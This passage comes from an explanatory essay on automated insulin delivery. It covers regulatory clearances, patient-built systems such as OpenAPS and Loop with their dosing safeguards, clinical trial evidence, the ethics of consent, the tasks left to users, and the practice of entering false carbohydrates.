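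Medtronic did provide a clinical trial, which enrolled 222 people and had no control group. Time in range rose from 54.4% to 71.4% in those aged 7 to 17 and from 66.5% to 80.2% in adults. However, 86% of the younger group and 75% of the adults had already been using a closed loop. During the run-in, researchers turned SmartGuard off except for people who had used automatic control on a Medtronic pump. Some of the improvement may therefore come from restoring automation that participants had lost during the run-in.

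The trial used one Medtronic sensor, the Simplera Sync. Medtronic simulated 88 days of use to support another, the Guardian 4, and reported comparable results. On January 14, 2026, FDA cleared SmartGuard for adults with type 2 diabetes who need insulin. Medtronic (2026) announced that these adults could use it with the Abbott-made sensor and that FDA had cleared the system for use with two faster-acting insulins. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company ran no new clinical studies for this clearance.

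Innolitics records another clearance on February 3, for a version that users can control through a phone app. On July 9, FDA granted a further clearance based on a comparison with that version, 28 days after receiving the application.

### Can small changes add up?

Critics can object that a chain of clearances lets small changes accumulate without new trials. Suppose FDA allowed each new version of a controller to reduce time in range by up to 2 percentage points. After five versions, users could have lost 10 points, nearly all of the 11-point benefit in the Control-IQ trial.

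The special controls require clinical evidence for all of an iAGC's intended uses, so resembling the previous version isn't enough. FDA also oversees these controllers more closely than some other devices. Its *Product Classification* lists them as ineligible for review by outside organizations and for a program that lets manufacturers report malfunctions in summary form.

The lack of new clinical studies for the January clearance is also less worrying than it sounds, because FDA had already approved the same algorithm for type 2 diabetes and the faster insulins as part of the 780G system, and Medtronic reused the trials behind those approvals. Changes can accumulate outside the 510(k) route too, since the 780G itself reached the market as a supplement to the 670G's application.

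The objection is stronger for new combinations of parts. FDA has cleared a change plan under which Medtronic can add sensors and pumps to SmartGuard without a new 510(k). A new sensor must meet minimum specifications, pass trials on virtual patients and then pass tests with the actual software. The plan doesn't require a trial of each new combination in people. Medtronic must apply again if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety.

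This saves time, and requiring a trial for every sensor might keep useful products from patients for years. But virtual patients and planned tests can only reveal problems that someone thought to include. Tandem's recall over unexpected boluses, for example, involved one pairing, Control-IQ+ with the Dexcom G7. A sensible safeguard would be to compare each new version with the original trial results as well as with its immediate predecessor, and to check real-world results soon after adding a component. FDA can already require such data from iAGC manufacturers.

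### The European route

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark rather than approval from a central agency like FDA. For higher-risk devices, an independent organization called a notified body reviews the evidence. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, puts closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class, and has no counterpart to FDA's three interoperable classes.

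A higher risk class doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait for patients. The 780G received its CE mark in 2020, under the EU's older rules, and FDA approval in 2023. For almost three years, European users could let Medtronic's controller give correction boluses, while Americans with a 670G or 770G still had to approve each one.

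## Systems built by patients

When the FDA approved the 670G in September 2016, some people with type 1 diabetes had already been running closed loops at home for more than a year. They had written the control software themselves or copied it from other patients, and no regulator had reviewed it. This is self-authorized use, in which a person lets a controller dose their own insulin without regulatory approval. The software is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that nobody sells the finished system, so each user has to build and set up their own.

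### Why these patients didn't wait

The earliest project, Nightscout, displayed data but did not control insulin. It began in 2013, when parents of children with diabetes wrote software to send a child's sensor readings to the internet so that they could check them from work or another bedroom.

In the same year, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand began building DIYPS, the "do-it-yourself pancreas system", because her sensor's alarms were too quiet to wake her. They added louder alarms, then forecasts and recommended doses, which Lewis still had to give by hand. In late 2014 they closed the loop by connecting the software to a pump, and in 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS. That year, Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop, an iPhone app. AndroidAPS later brought the OpenAPS algorithm to Android phones.

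The community's slogan was #WeAreNotWaiting. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* lists the community's frustrations as slow commercial development, cost and a lack of customization. The 670G did little to address customization, since its users could not lower their glucose target below 120 mg/dL, whereas Loop users set their own.

Early users also needed a pump that third-party software could control. Some older Medtronic pumps accepted unsecured remote commands, according to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021). This weakness made home-built loops possible, but it could also have let a stranger control the pump.

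### How the OpenAPS design limits dosing

OpenAPS runs on a computer outside the pump, so the connection between them can fail at any time. According to the published OpenAPS reference design, the original algorithm, oref0, allows for this by giving no boluses and changing only the basal rate, usually for 30 minutes at a time. If no new command arrives, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to its preset program. The controller picks each rate so that glucose should stay in a safe range even if the rate runs for its full duration and nobody intervenes.

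The basic forecast uses the same arithmetic as a pump's dose calculator:

eventual glucose = current glucose − correction factor × net insulin on board

Net insulin on board includes boluses and any basal insulin above or below the preset program. Suppose a person's glucose is 190 mg/dL, their target is 120, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 and they have 0.6 units on board. Those 0.6 units should bring glucose down to 160, so they need another 0.8 units to reach the target. Giving that over 30 minutes adds 1.6 units an hour to their usual basal rate of 1, for a total of 2.6.

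More advanced versions also compare the change in glucose over the last 15 minutes with the change insulin alone should have caused. If insulin should have lowered this person's glucose by 15 mg/dL but it rose by 9, the controller adds the difference of 24 to the forecast. The forecast becomes 184, and the calculated rate rises to about 3.6 units an hour. But OpenAPS caps the rate at the lowest of three values: the pump's maximum, three times the highest basal rate in the day's program, and four times the program's current rate. For someone whose program is 1 unit an hour all day, the cap is 3 units an hour.

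Later versions forecast several glucose paths. One includes only the effect of insulin, another assumes that the carbohydrates the user entered are still being absorbed, a third assumes that an unexplained rise gradually fades, and a fourth assumes that the pump stops basal insulin. The controller holds back insulin if the relevant paths fall too low. Even the original algorithm is cautious when its information conflicts. For example, if glucose is rising but the forecast is below target, it cancels any temporary rate and waits.

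OpenAPS also limits how much net insulin on board temporary basal rates can add beyond the amount from boluses. At the default limit of zero, the controller can cut insulin before a predicted low and replace some of it during the recovery, but it can't add insulin just because glucose is high. A new user therefore starts near the second step of JDRF's roadmap and gives the controller more authority by raising this limit. The FDA required new evidence for the equivalent step in a commercial product, while an OpenAPS user only needs to be satisfied with how the system has worked so far.

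According to OpenAPS, the cap on the basal rate means that a patient can always recover from the worst possible malfunction by eating carbohydrates, but this is true only if the patient is awake or an alarm wakes them. If a fault kept renewing a rate of 3 units an hour during five hours of sleep, a person who needed 1 unit an hour would get 10 units too many.

### Automatic small boluses

The designers left boluses out of oref0 because pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally not how often they accept one. A program that mistakenly repeated a bolus command could give a lethal dose, while repeating a basal command only continues delivery at the same rate for longer.

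However, a temporary basal rate is slow to add insulin at mealtimes. A later algorithm, oref1, can give small boluses every five minutes, each up to a third of the insulin the person needs. In the example above, the person needs 1.28 units, so oref1 could give about 0.43 units at once. A basal rate at the cap would take about 13 minutes to add as much.

Before each of these boluses, the controller sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe level even if no more food is absorbed. It also checks the pump's dosing history, confirms that no bolus is in progress and reads the insulin reservoir twice, to avoid acting on an old recommendation. If two controllers gave a bolus at once, the person would still get only two-thirds of the required dose. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* describes a looser limit of half the required insulin, along with a cap on each bolus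 equal to a set number of minutes' worth of basal insulin.

This change gave the software more authority than the size of the boluses suggests. The ban on boluses protected the user even if the rest of the dosing software was wrong, while the new checks work only if the software runs them correctly. OpenAPS recommends that new users stay with oref0 until they are satisfied it is safe, and oref1 originally allowed the small boluses only while a meal was still affecting glucose.

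AndroidAPS adds fixed ceilings on the insulin-on-board setting. *Wichtigste AAPS-Funktionalitäten* lists them as 3 units for a child, 7 for a teenager and 12 for an adult. These would catch a badly mistyped setting, but 12 units could lower the glucose of the person in the example by 600 mg/dL, so the user still has to choose a much lower limit.

### The Loop study

Lum and colleagues followed 558 new Loop users in the United States for six months. The users were between 1 and 71 years old, and 236 were under 14. They set up Loop on their own or with the community's instructions, and the researchers gave no advice on how to use it.

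Time in range rose from 67% to 73%, with more of the gain at night. Time below 54 mg/dL was already low and fell slightly. HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.5%, and there were no confirmed cases of ketoacidosis.

The figures for severe hypoglycemia are harder to interpret. Participants recalled 247 episodes from the three months before the study, a rate of 181 per 100 people per year. During the study the rate was 18.7, about a tenth as high, but the researchers measured it differently, asking about new episodes every week and counting only those that met a strict definition. Twenty-nine participants accounted for about two-thirds of the earlier episodes. Some people may also have turned to Loop after an unusually bad few months, in which case their rate would probably have fallen anyway.

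Even the lower rate is well above that in the 670G and Control-IQ trials, in which nobody using the closed loop had severe hypoglycemia. Lum and colleagues suggest that they may have found more episodes by asking participants every week, or that participants had less clinical oversight or a higher risk to begin with. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 confirmed episodes to Loop.

Self-selection limits what can be concluded from the study. Of the participants who reported their household income, 70% had at least $100,000 a year, and most participants already controlled their glucose well. People who build their own medical device are probably also unusually willing to adjust its settings and investigate when it fails. Like the 670G's pivotal trial, the study had no control group. The researchers also excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all for providing too little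 data, and some of them may have quickly given up on Loop.

### The CREATE trial

A randomized trial can control for motivation, because volunteers in both groups wanted the system. The CREATE trial, published in September 2022, assigned 44 people to open-source automated insulin delivery and 53 to a sensor-augmented pump. The 97 participants were 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 adults aged 16 to 70. The open-source group used a modified version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm, a Dexcom sensor and a pump that was not yet on sale.

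After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group, according to ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023). The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day, and there was no sign that the effect depended on age. The control group's decline accounted for about a quarter of the unadjusted difference. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

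CREATE provides good evidence that the algorithm improves glucose control. Its safety evidence is thinner, since only 44 people used the system, for a combined total of about 20 years. They had no episodes of severe hypoglycemia, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 episodes a year per 100 users. The trial also can't show how safely people build such a system alone, because the researchers chose the hardware and software. The volunteers weren't typical patients either. 2 Minute Medicine notes that they started with relatively low HbA1c and that few of them were less well-off.

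Later evidence is consistent with CREATE. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a crossover trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people, whose glucose results were similar to those achieved with commercial systems.

### The argument from consent

Adults with type 1 diabetes choose their own insulin doses. A clinician helps set the plan, but nobody approves each dose, even though a large enough mistake could kill the patient. If informed adults may take that risk when dosing by hand, it seems inconsistent to forbid them from delegating some of the same decisions to software they have chosen. They would suffer most of the harm if the software failed.

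The argument depends on patients being informed. On May 17, 2019, FDA (2019) warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorized diabetes devices, and said in a news release that it was concerned patients might not fully understand the risks. It had received a report of an insulin overdose in someone using an unauthorized dosing system. The patient needed medical treatment but survived. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reported that another unauthorized device was converting the sensor's signal into glucose values with its own algorithm. AJMC reported that the exact cause of the overdose was unclear.

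One overdose illustrates a risk that is hard to understand in advance, though it doesn't establish how dangerous these systems are. OpenAPS is designed to make consent easier by using settings and calculations that patients already know. A patient can understand all of those and still not know that another component is giving false readings.

Users of commercial systems also face undiscovered faults, as the recalls show, but the manufacturer has a legal duty to investigate complaints and correct the product. No one has this duty for a patient-built system, and an adult who knows this can reasonably accept the risk. JDRF responded to the warning by noting that a growing number of people had benefited from these systems.

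The argument is weaker when a parent chooses the system for a three-year-old, who can't accept the risk. The parent has to justify it as better for the child than the alternatives. In early 2019, when the Loop study began enrolling, the FDA had not approved a hybrid closed loop for children under 7. Loop was easier to justify for these children because the main alternative was a parent adjusting insulin by hand, often in the middle of the night.

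US families can now choose an authorized system for a child as young as 2. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, compared open-source systems with Tandem's in young people in British Columbia and found similar glucose control. This result is reassuring for families already using open-source systems, but gives other parents less reason to choose one unless they can't afford or obtain a commercial product. A child's system also needs supervision from people who didn't choose it. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a survey of 104 school nurses about these responsibilities.

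A patient's consent doesn't oblige a clinician to recommend an unauthorized device. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* reports that some professional groups have advised against recommending one. But a clinician who declines to recommend a system can still review its data, correct a dangerous basal rate and make sure the patient has a backup plan. Refusing to discuss the system is hard to defend, because the patient will probably keep using it with less help. A 2022 international consensus statement supported open-source systems as a treatment option and advised health professionals to learn about them and support the people who choose them.

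A developer who publishes code doesn't give anyone insulin, and each user decides whether to install the code. But the developer may never meet the users, and one mistake can reach thousands of them. Lum and colleagues cite an estimate of about 9,000 Loop users, based on orders for the radio device that connects the phone to the pump. Consent covers the risks that a developer discloses, but it doesn't excuse hiding a known fault or choosing reckless default settings. This is another reason to start the limit on extra insulin at zero, which gives people who never change the setting the most cautious version.

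### From Loop to Tidepool Loop and twiist

Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software, decided in 2018 to take Loop through FDA review, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. Innolitics reports that the Loop study supplied real-world evidence for the application. Some of the study's authors were Tidepool employees. On January 23, 2023, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop as an interoperable controller for people aged 6 and over with type 1 diabetes. The review took 767 days, according to the database entry *K203689*.

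After clearance, the controller still needed a compatible pump before patients could use it. DiabetesWise reports that Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their plan for one in 2023, while Insulet concentrated on its own Omnipod 5. The controller reached patients through twiist, a pump system developed by DEKA Research and Development and sold by Sequel Med Tech. Brusco (2024) reported that twiist was cleared in March 2024 for people aged 6 and over with type 1 diabetes. DEKA used Tidepool Loop as the existing device for comparison with its version of the controller.

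The division of decisions between user and software changed little in DEKA's cleared version of Loop. Most people using the community version let it adjust basal insulin automatically. According to Innolitics, DEKA's version does the same and can recommend a correction bolus, but the user has to confirm it. In this respect, DEKA's version has less authority than oref1 or Control-IQ.

The larger changes were in everything around the algorithm:

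| | Community Loop | Cleared versions |
|---|---|---|
| How people get it | Build the app from published code | Prescription |
| Pump connection | Separate radio device, often with a pump not designed for outside control | Pump authorized to accept commands from a separate controller |
| Software | Several variants, which users can change | Version that FDA reviewed |
| Minimum age | None enforced; youngest study participant was 1 | 6 |
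| Who handles faults | Users and volunteers | Manufacturers with legal duties |

Tidepool says its clearance took hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests, along with simulations and risk assessments. The twiist pump also measures the volume of each small dose it delivers, which the software alone could not do. Users gave up the freedom to alter the code but kept some of the customization that had attracted people to Loop. Sequel Med Tech (2026) claims that twiist has the widest range of glucose targets of any US system and lets users correct a meal entry afterward.

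Sequel then tested twiist in 307 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed insulin. In the 13-week trial, time in range rose from 57% to 73%, and average HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points from 8.1%. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia. One person had ketoacidosis, which Sequel said was unrelated to the device. The participants were more varied than those in the Loop study; 26% were Black, compared with about 1%.

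Like the Loop study, the trial had no control group. It was also a weak test of whether the controller prevents lows, because participants spent less than 1% of their time below 70 mg/dL before they started. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the FDA cleared twiist for adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026. She adds that, according to clinicians who know the system, raising its maximum basal rate lets it correct high glucose quickly even in people who rarely bolus. As with OpenAPS, changing one setting can give the controller much more authority.

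## What the user still has to do

A hybrid closed loop depends on its user, whether a manufacturer or a volunteer wrote the software. This arrangement is often called having a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers four jobs: supplying information the sensor can't measure, such as the size of the next meal; sometimes approving a dose before the pump delivers it; changing sensors, tubing and insulin; and restoring the system or treating the patient when automatic control fails.

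A designer can remove one of these jobs and leave the rest. Automatic correction boluses removed an approval step, and factory-calibrated sensors removed some maintenance, but the user still has to deal with tubing that comes loose at night.

### One day and night

An adult who uses a MiniMed 780G might estimate that her breakfast contains 45 grams of carbohydrate, enter the number and confirm the bolus. At one unit for every 10 grams, she gets 4.5 units. She supplies information and approves a dose within a few seconds, so people easily confuse the two jobs. She also has to time the bolus. UCLH, a London hospital trust, advises young users to bolus 10 to 15 minutes before eating, because a late bolus lets glucose spike and the controller may respond with more insulin than they need.

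Through the morning, the controller adjusts her insulin every five minutes and gives any corrections automatically. Before a run after work, she switches on the higher exercise target because the controller can't predict the run. In the evening, she refills the insulin reservoir and replaces the infusion set. She also replaces the sensor about once a week. According to the FDA, the Simplera Sync sensor lasts up to six days, plus a 24-hour grace period.

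A user probably still gives about five boluses a day. T1D Exchange (2026) reported that people who counted carbohydrates precisely averaged 5.1 boluses a day and 66% time in range, while those who used a simpler method averaged 4.5 and 64%. A rough carbohydrate estimate may therefore often be good enough.

The five boluses deliver much of the insulin, even though they are far outnumbered by the 288 automatic decisions. Among the Loop users whom Lum and colleagues followed, automatically adjusted basal insulin made up 54% of the total and boluses the other 46%. A large mistake in one of these boluses is also hard to undo. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that a closed loop can't make up for an excessive bolus given for overestimated carbohydrates.

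On most nights the user can sleep without doing anything, but a blockage alarm may wake her at 3 a.m. She then has to find the fault, replace the tubing and decide whether she needs an injection. On the older 670G, a blockage also ended automatic control. Users who wanted the pump to suspend insulin for low glucose after such an exit had to turn that feature on themselves, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*. Rescue is the rarest of the four jobs and requires the most knowledge, often when the user has just woken up.

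### Why people stopped using the 670G's automatic mode

Nearly everyone finished the 670G's pivotal trial, but ordinary patients were less persistent. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) enrolled 84 people who started the system at a clinic between May 2017 and May 2018, and 79 of them, aged 9 to 61, provided data afterward. Of the 68 people with data at one week, 67 had started successfully. By three months, at least 22 of the 79 (28%) had stopped using Auto Mode. The figure was 34% at six months, 35% at nine and 33% at twelve, so most of those who stopped did so early.

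Of the 26 people who had stopped by one year, 16 cited problems with the sensor. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. People who continued did so mainly because they wanted more time in range. Higher use of Auto Mode was associated with better HbA1c at every visit, although people who manage their diabetes well may also find it easier to stay in Auto Mode.

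*Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 young people with an average age of 15.7. Within six months, 28 of them (30%) had stopped, meaning they used the closed loop less than 10% of the time. About two-thirds of the 28 stopped between the third and sixth months. They rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time needed to make the system work as its worst features. Some were disappointed with their glucose control, and parents mentioned the expense.

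Young people with poorer glucose control, who had the most to gain from the device, were more likely to stop using it. Each additional percentage point of HbA1c at the start multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7 (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 6.3). The pattern isn't certain, however. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found no clear difference in starting HbA1c between the 10 children who stopped and the 61 who continued, though 10 may be too few to detect one.

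Counting only the people who quit also misses a gradual decline in use. In the Australian group, time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. In a US study of 276 people with the 670G, reported by the limbic, people under 26 used automatic mode 71% of the time and their use declined over the year, while use among people aged 60 and over held steady at 85%.

### Time in automatic mode on later systems

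*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that users of the 780G, Control-IQ, the French DBLG1 system and Loop spent a median of more than 80% of their time in closed loop. That is higher than most of the 670G figures but no higher than what the older adults achieved with the 670G.

Such medians can overstate how much people use a system, because those who quit may stop sending data. Lum and colleagues calculated that Loop was adjusting basal insulin at least 83% of the time, but only among the 481 participants who still provided data at six months. Another 77 had stopped providing data. Fifteen of them said they had quit Loop, and it is not known whether the other 62 had. The share who quit was therefore between 3% and 14%, and even the higher figure is well below the share who quit the 670G.

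More recently, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* found a similarly low rate. Of 80 children and adolescents, 4 stopped within six months, compared with 28 of 92 in Messer and colleagues' study. Better equipment is a likely reason for the difference, since later systems need fewer calibrations and give fewer alerts. But the 76 who completed the newer study began with an average HbA1c of 7.4%, against 8.8% in the earlier one. If poor control does predict quitting, the newer system's users were less likely to quit from the start.

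### Alarms and trust

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after too many alarms that didn't matter. If a pump sounds three times a night, the user hears about 90 alarms a month, and perhaps all but one could have waited until morning. Silencing the pump starts to look sensible, but a user who does so will miss the alarm that required getting out of bed.

Alarms led some children to give up glucose sensors before closed loops were common. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed 75 children with insulin pumps and found that 25 stopped using their sensors within two years. Seven of them cited too many alarms, the most common specific reason. A closed loop can reduce alarms by preventing some high and low glucose levels, but it adds alarms about its own operation.

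Users who trust the controller too little intervene when it is already correcting the problem. A user who sees 220 mg/dL and injects extra insulin by pen may not realize that the controller gave a correction ten minutes earlier, and the pump won't count the injection. Users can also trust the controller so much that they neglect the jobs they still have. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that neglecting mealtime boluses or equipment can have more serious consequences with a closed loop than with standard treatment.

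How much to trust a controller therefore depends on the task. Users can reasonably trust it to make small overnight adjustments, but not to handle a large lunch they haven't announced.

### Entering carbohydrates that nobody eats

Some users get more insulin by entering food they haven't eaten, which they call "fake carbs". Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 120, and the pump is set to give one unit for every 50 mg/dL above target. The full correction is 2.6 units, but 1.6 units are still active from earlier doses, so the pump recommends 1 unit. The user thinks this is too little and enters 20 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit for every 10 grams, the pump adds 2 units, unless it also reduces meal doses to account for active insulin.

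The user now has 4.6 units of insulin working. If the settings are right, these will in theory lower glucose by 230 mg/dL, from 250 to 20, which could leave the user unconscious. The controller can withhold basal insulin, but at 1 unit an hour it needs two hours to offset the extra 2 units. If illness has made the user less sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by only 28 mg/dL, the same 4.6 units bring it to about 121. Without the false entry, it would have settled at about 177. The false entry can therefore produce a dangerous overdose or almost exactly the right dose, depending on a change in insulin sensitivity that the user may have noticed and the controller hasn't detected.

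Users can have good reasons to enter false carbohydrates. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old woman who used AndroidAPS described needing more insulin at certain times in her cycle. When changing her settings didn't work, she began adding false carbohydrates so that the algorithm would dose "a little more aggressively". On a system like hers, a false entry can trigger a bolus and also make the controller forecast a glucose rise from food that doesn't exist. The controller may then keep adding insulin to prevent that rise.

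DiabetesNet advises against the practice and recommends changing the settings instead. That is good advice for a problem that recurs every afternoon, but it is less useful for someone who has caught a cold or whose insulin needs change for a week each month.

There is little evidence about whether entering false carbohydrates works. TrialX's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System* describes a randomized crossover trial in Athens that was still recruiting in May 2026. Forty 780G users aged 7 to 18 who habitually enter false carbohydrates will spend two weeks doing so and two weeks not. The investigators expect no benefit and mention clinical evidence that supports this view, but they also describe their study as the first structured evaluation of the practice.

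The design will leave part of the question open. The investigators will first optimize each pump, with a target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of two hours. The trial can therefore show whether false entries help when the controller is already well tuned, but many people may use them because their controller is not well tuned. The trial also excludes anyone with recent hypoglycemia, who might be the most likely to be harmed.

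A safer alternative is the "Boost" button in CamAPS FX, a hybrid closed-loop app, for times when the user needs more insulin. While Boost is on, the controller calculates doses as if daily insulin needs were about 35% higher, but it keeps the same target and still responds to glucose. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from 7,464 users. They typically turned Boost on about four times a week for 65 minutes at a time, starting at an average glucose of 229 mg/dL. Half of them spent essentially no time below 70 mg/dL while Boost was on. One person had severe hypoglycemia with Boost on, shortly after a manual overcorrection.

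That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the analysis assigned each glucose reading to the mode that was on at the time. Insulin delivered during Boost keeps lowering glucose for hours, but a typical Boost lasts about an hour. A low caused by Boost would often occur after Boost had ended, and the analysis would count it as ordinary closed-loop time. Still, users spent a median of only 2.1% of their time outside both special modes below 70 mg/dL.

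A person who enters false carbohydrates may well be both defeating a safeguard and correcting a poor controller. The controller's doses can be wrong for that person on that day, and an adult who could legally inject the same insulin by pen has a fair claim to decide the dose. But the false entry gets around the allowance for insulin on board and leaves a record of meals that never happened. A clinician who uses that record to adjust the carbohydrate ratio may make the settings worse.

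The best response to frequent false carbohydrate entries is to treat them as a sign that the user is dissatisfied with the controller. The clinician should ask about them without blame and check the settings. The manufacturer should offer a direct way to request more insulin, with a limit on its effect. If a system has no such control, some users will enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten to get more insulin.

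### Four hazards of relying on automation

In its 2023 guidance, FDA asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to consider four ways automation can make users less safe. The guidance presents these as possibilities and includes no data from insulin users. The studies of people who stopped using the 670G weren't designed to measure them either, so the case for each one here is largely inferred from fields such as aviation, with a few observations from diabetes.

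FDA defines complacency as monitoring a technology less often or less carefully because the user suspects fewer errors. A closed loop is meant to reduce monitoring to some extent. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* reports interviews in which parents said they had become more willing to allow school trips and sleepovers. This is direct evidence that people relax their supervision, but it would be evidence of complacency only if they also missed faults they would otherwise have caught.

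Automation bias is the tendency to believe automated information without checking it. The closest example is the Omnipod 5 app that misread decimal points, because users approved wrong doses that were visible on the screen. It isn't clear from the injury reports whether those users trusted the app too much or were just in a hurry. Relying on a sensor that is authorized for dosing isn't necessarily bias, because the user may have no particular reason to doubt it.

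Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the state of the patient or the device because the automation has been making the decisions. The 670G's exits from automated mode created an obvious risk of this, since a user could wrongly assume that low-glucose suspension was still protecting them. The design implies this risk, but only a study of users' responses could show how often they made the mistake.

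Skill degradation is the loss of skill at tasks that automation has taken over. Users of hybrid closed-loop systems still count carbohydrates several times a day, so they should keep that skill. They get less practice at calculating corrections and judging whether a basal rate is right, which they need to do when automatic control stops. A researcher could test for skill loss by asking people to work out doses before they start using a closed loop and again a year later.

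Users also learn habits that suit only automatic control. Bradford Hospitals' *Hybrid closed loop pumps* tells users to treat a low with 5 to 8 grams of glucose, less than they would need with injections or an ordinary pump, presumably because the controller has already cut their insulin. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, recommends 15 grams for people on insulin pumps. Someone who returns to manual control after a year and eats 5 grams from habit may not recover from the low.

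The FDA recommends that manufacturers record how trial participants respond to faults and fallback modes. These records would be much better evidence on all four hazards than asking people whether they trust their device.

### Satisfaction, fear and sleep

Users have to find the work worthwhile, and randomized trials suggest that they often do. According to a flyer from MiniMed, people in the ADAPT trial who switched to the 780G improved by 6.1 points on a treatment satisfaction questionnaire, compared with 0.2 points for those who kept using injections and a glucose sensor. Their fear of hypoglycemia scores fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.7 in the control group.

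*Six Months of Hybrid Closed-Loop Versus Manual Insulin Delivery*, a trial with 120 adults, also found that people in the closed-loop group were more satisfied with managing their diabetes. Those in the control group decided their own doses and tested their blood by finger prick.

Both trials changed more than the automation. The ADAPT control group had no pump, and the control group in the larger trial had no continuous sensor readings to guide their dosing. Some of the satisfaction may have come from giving up injections or finger pricks. Participants also knew which treatment they had, which could bias their questionnaire answers more than their blood test results. A person can also be satisfied with a device and still have diabetes distress, the emotional strain of living with the condition.

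The evidence on sleep is weaker. Drug Delivery Business reported company data in which the 780G reduced nighttime alarms by 45% and increased uninterrupted sleep by 30 minutes. This would be valuable, especially for parents who get up to check a child's glucose, but the figures don't come from a randomized comparison.

### Who can supervise safely

Training probably affects whether people keep using a system. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* describes a program for children and adolescents starting the 670G. Three months after starting Auto Mode, none of them had dropped out, whereas in Lal and colleagues' study at least 28% had stopped by then. The comparison is only suggestive, because about a fifth of the eligible families declined to join the training study, and those families may have been the most likely to struggle.

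Cost affects safety when it interrupts supplies. A closed loop can't run without a sensor, so someone who can't afford the next one has to return to manual dosing at short notice. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* lists supply and reimbursement problems among the reasons people stop. It also reports that 31% of users in one diverse group of adults never turned the closed loop on. People with unreliable supplies need manual skills the most, because they are more likely to have to use them without warning.

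Young children rely on other people for all four jobs. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* required an adult to be with each child every night. A family with one parent on night shifts might find that hard to arrange, and during the day the child may pass between teachers and relatives who know little about diabetes.

Adults also need a rescuer if they lose consciousness. Under the British hospital guideline, staff should give standard emergency treatment and, if the low glucose persists, remove the pump and its tube. Suspending the pump works too slowly to be enough on its own. Once glucose is normal, staff have to restart insulin by some route to prevent ketoacidosis.

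## Removing meal announcements

Announcing meals is the most frequent task that a hybrid closed loop leaves to its user, and developers are now trying to remove it. It is also the hardest to delegate, because the controller usually has to infer a meal from the rise in glucose that follows, whereas the user knows about it beforehand.

### The cost of a late dose

Suppose a person with a glucose of 120 mg/dL sits down at noon to a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, they need 6 units. With a hybrid system, they can give the bolus at 11:45. Without an announcement, the controller has to detect the meal first, which typically takes 25 to 40 minutes, according to Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of 69 studies. With the usual timings for rapid-acting insulin, the two doses compare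 as follows:

| | Bolus before eating | Dose after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pump delivers insulin | 11:45 | 12:25 to 12:40 |
| Insulin begins to work | 11:55 to 12:00 | 12:35 to 12:55 |
| Maximum effect | 12:25 to 12:45 | 1:05 to 1:40 |
| Insulin has worn off | 3:45 to 5:45 | 4:25 to 6:40 |

If glucose starts rising ten minutes after the first bite and climbs by 2 mg/dL a minute, it reaches 170 to 210 mg/dL before the late dose begins to work. It then keeps climbing while the insulin builds up.

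The late dose also leaves more insulin active in the afternoon. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, this meal can raise it by 300, so at 2 mg/dL a minute the body finishes absorbing the food at 2:40. By the straight-line formula with a four-hour duration, 1.6 units of the early dose are still active then, compared with 3 units of the late dose, given at 12:40. Both doses should eventually bring glucose back to 120, but the late one is more likely to cause hypoglycemia if the controller has given extra insulin because of the high peak or the person goes for a run.

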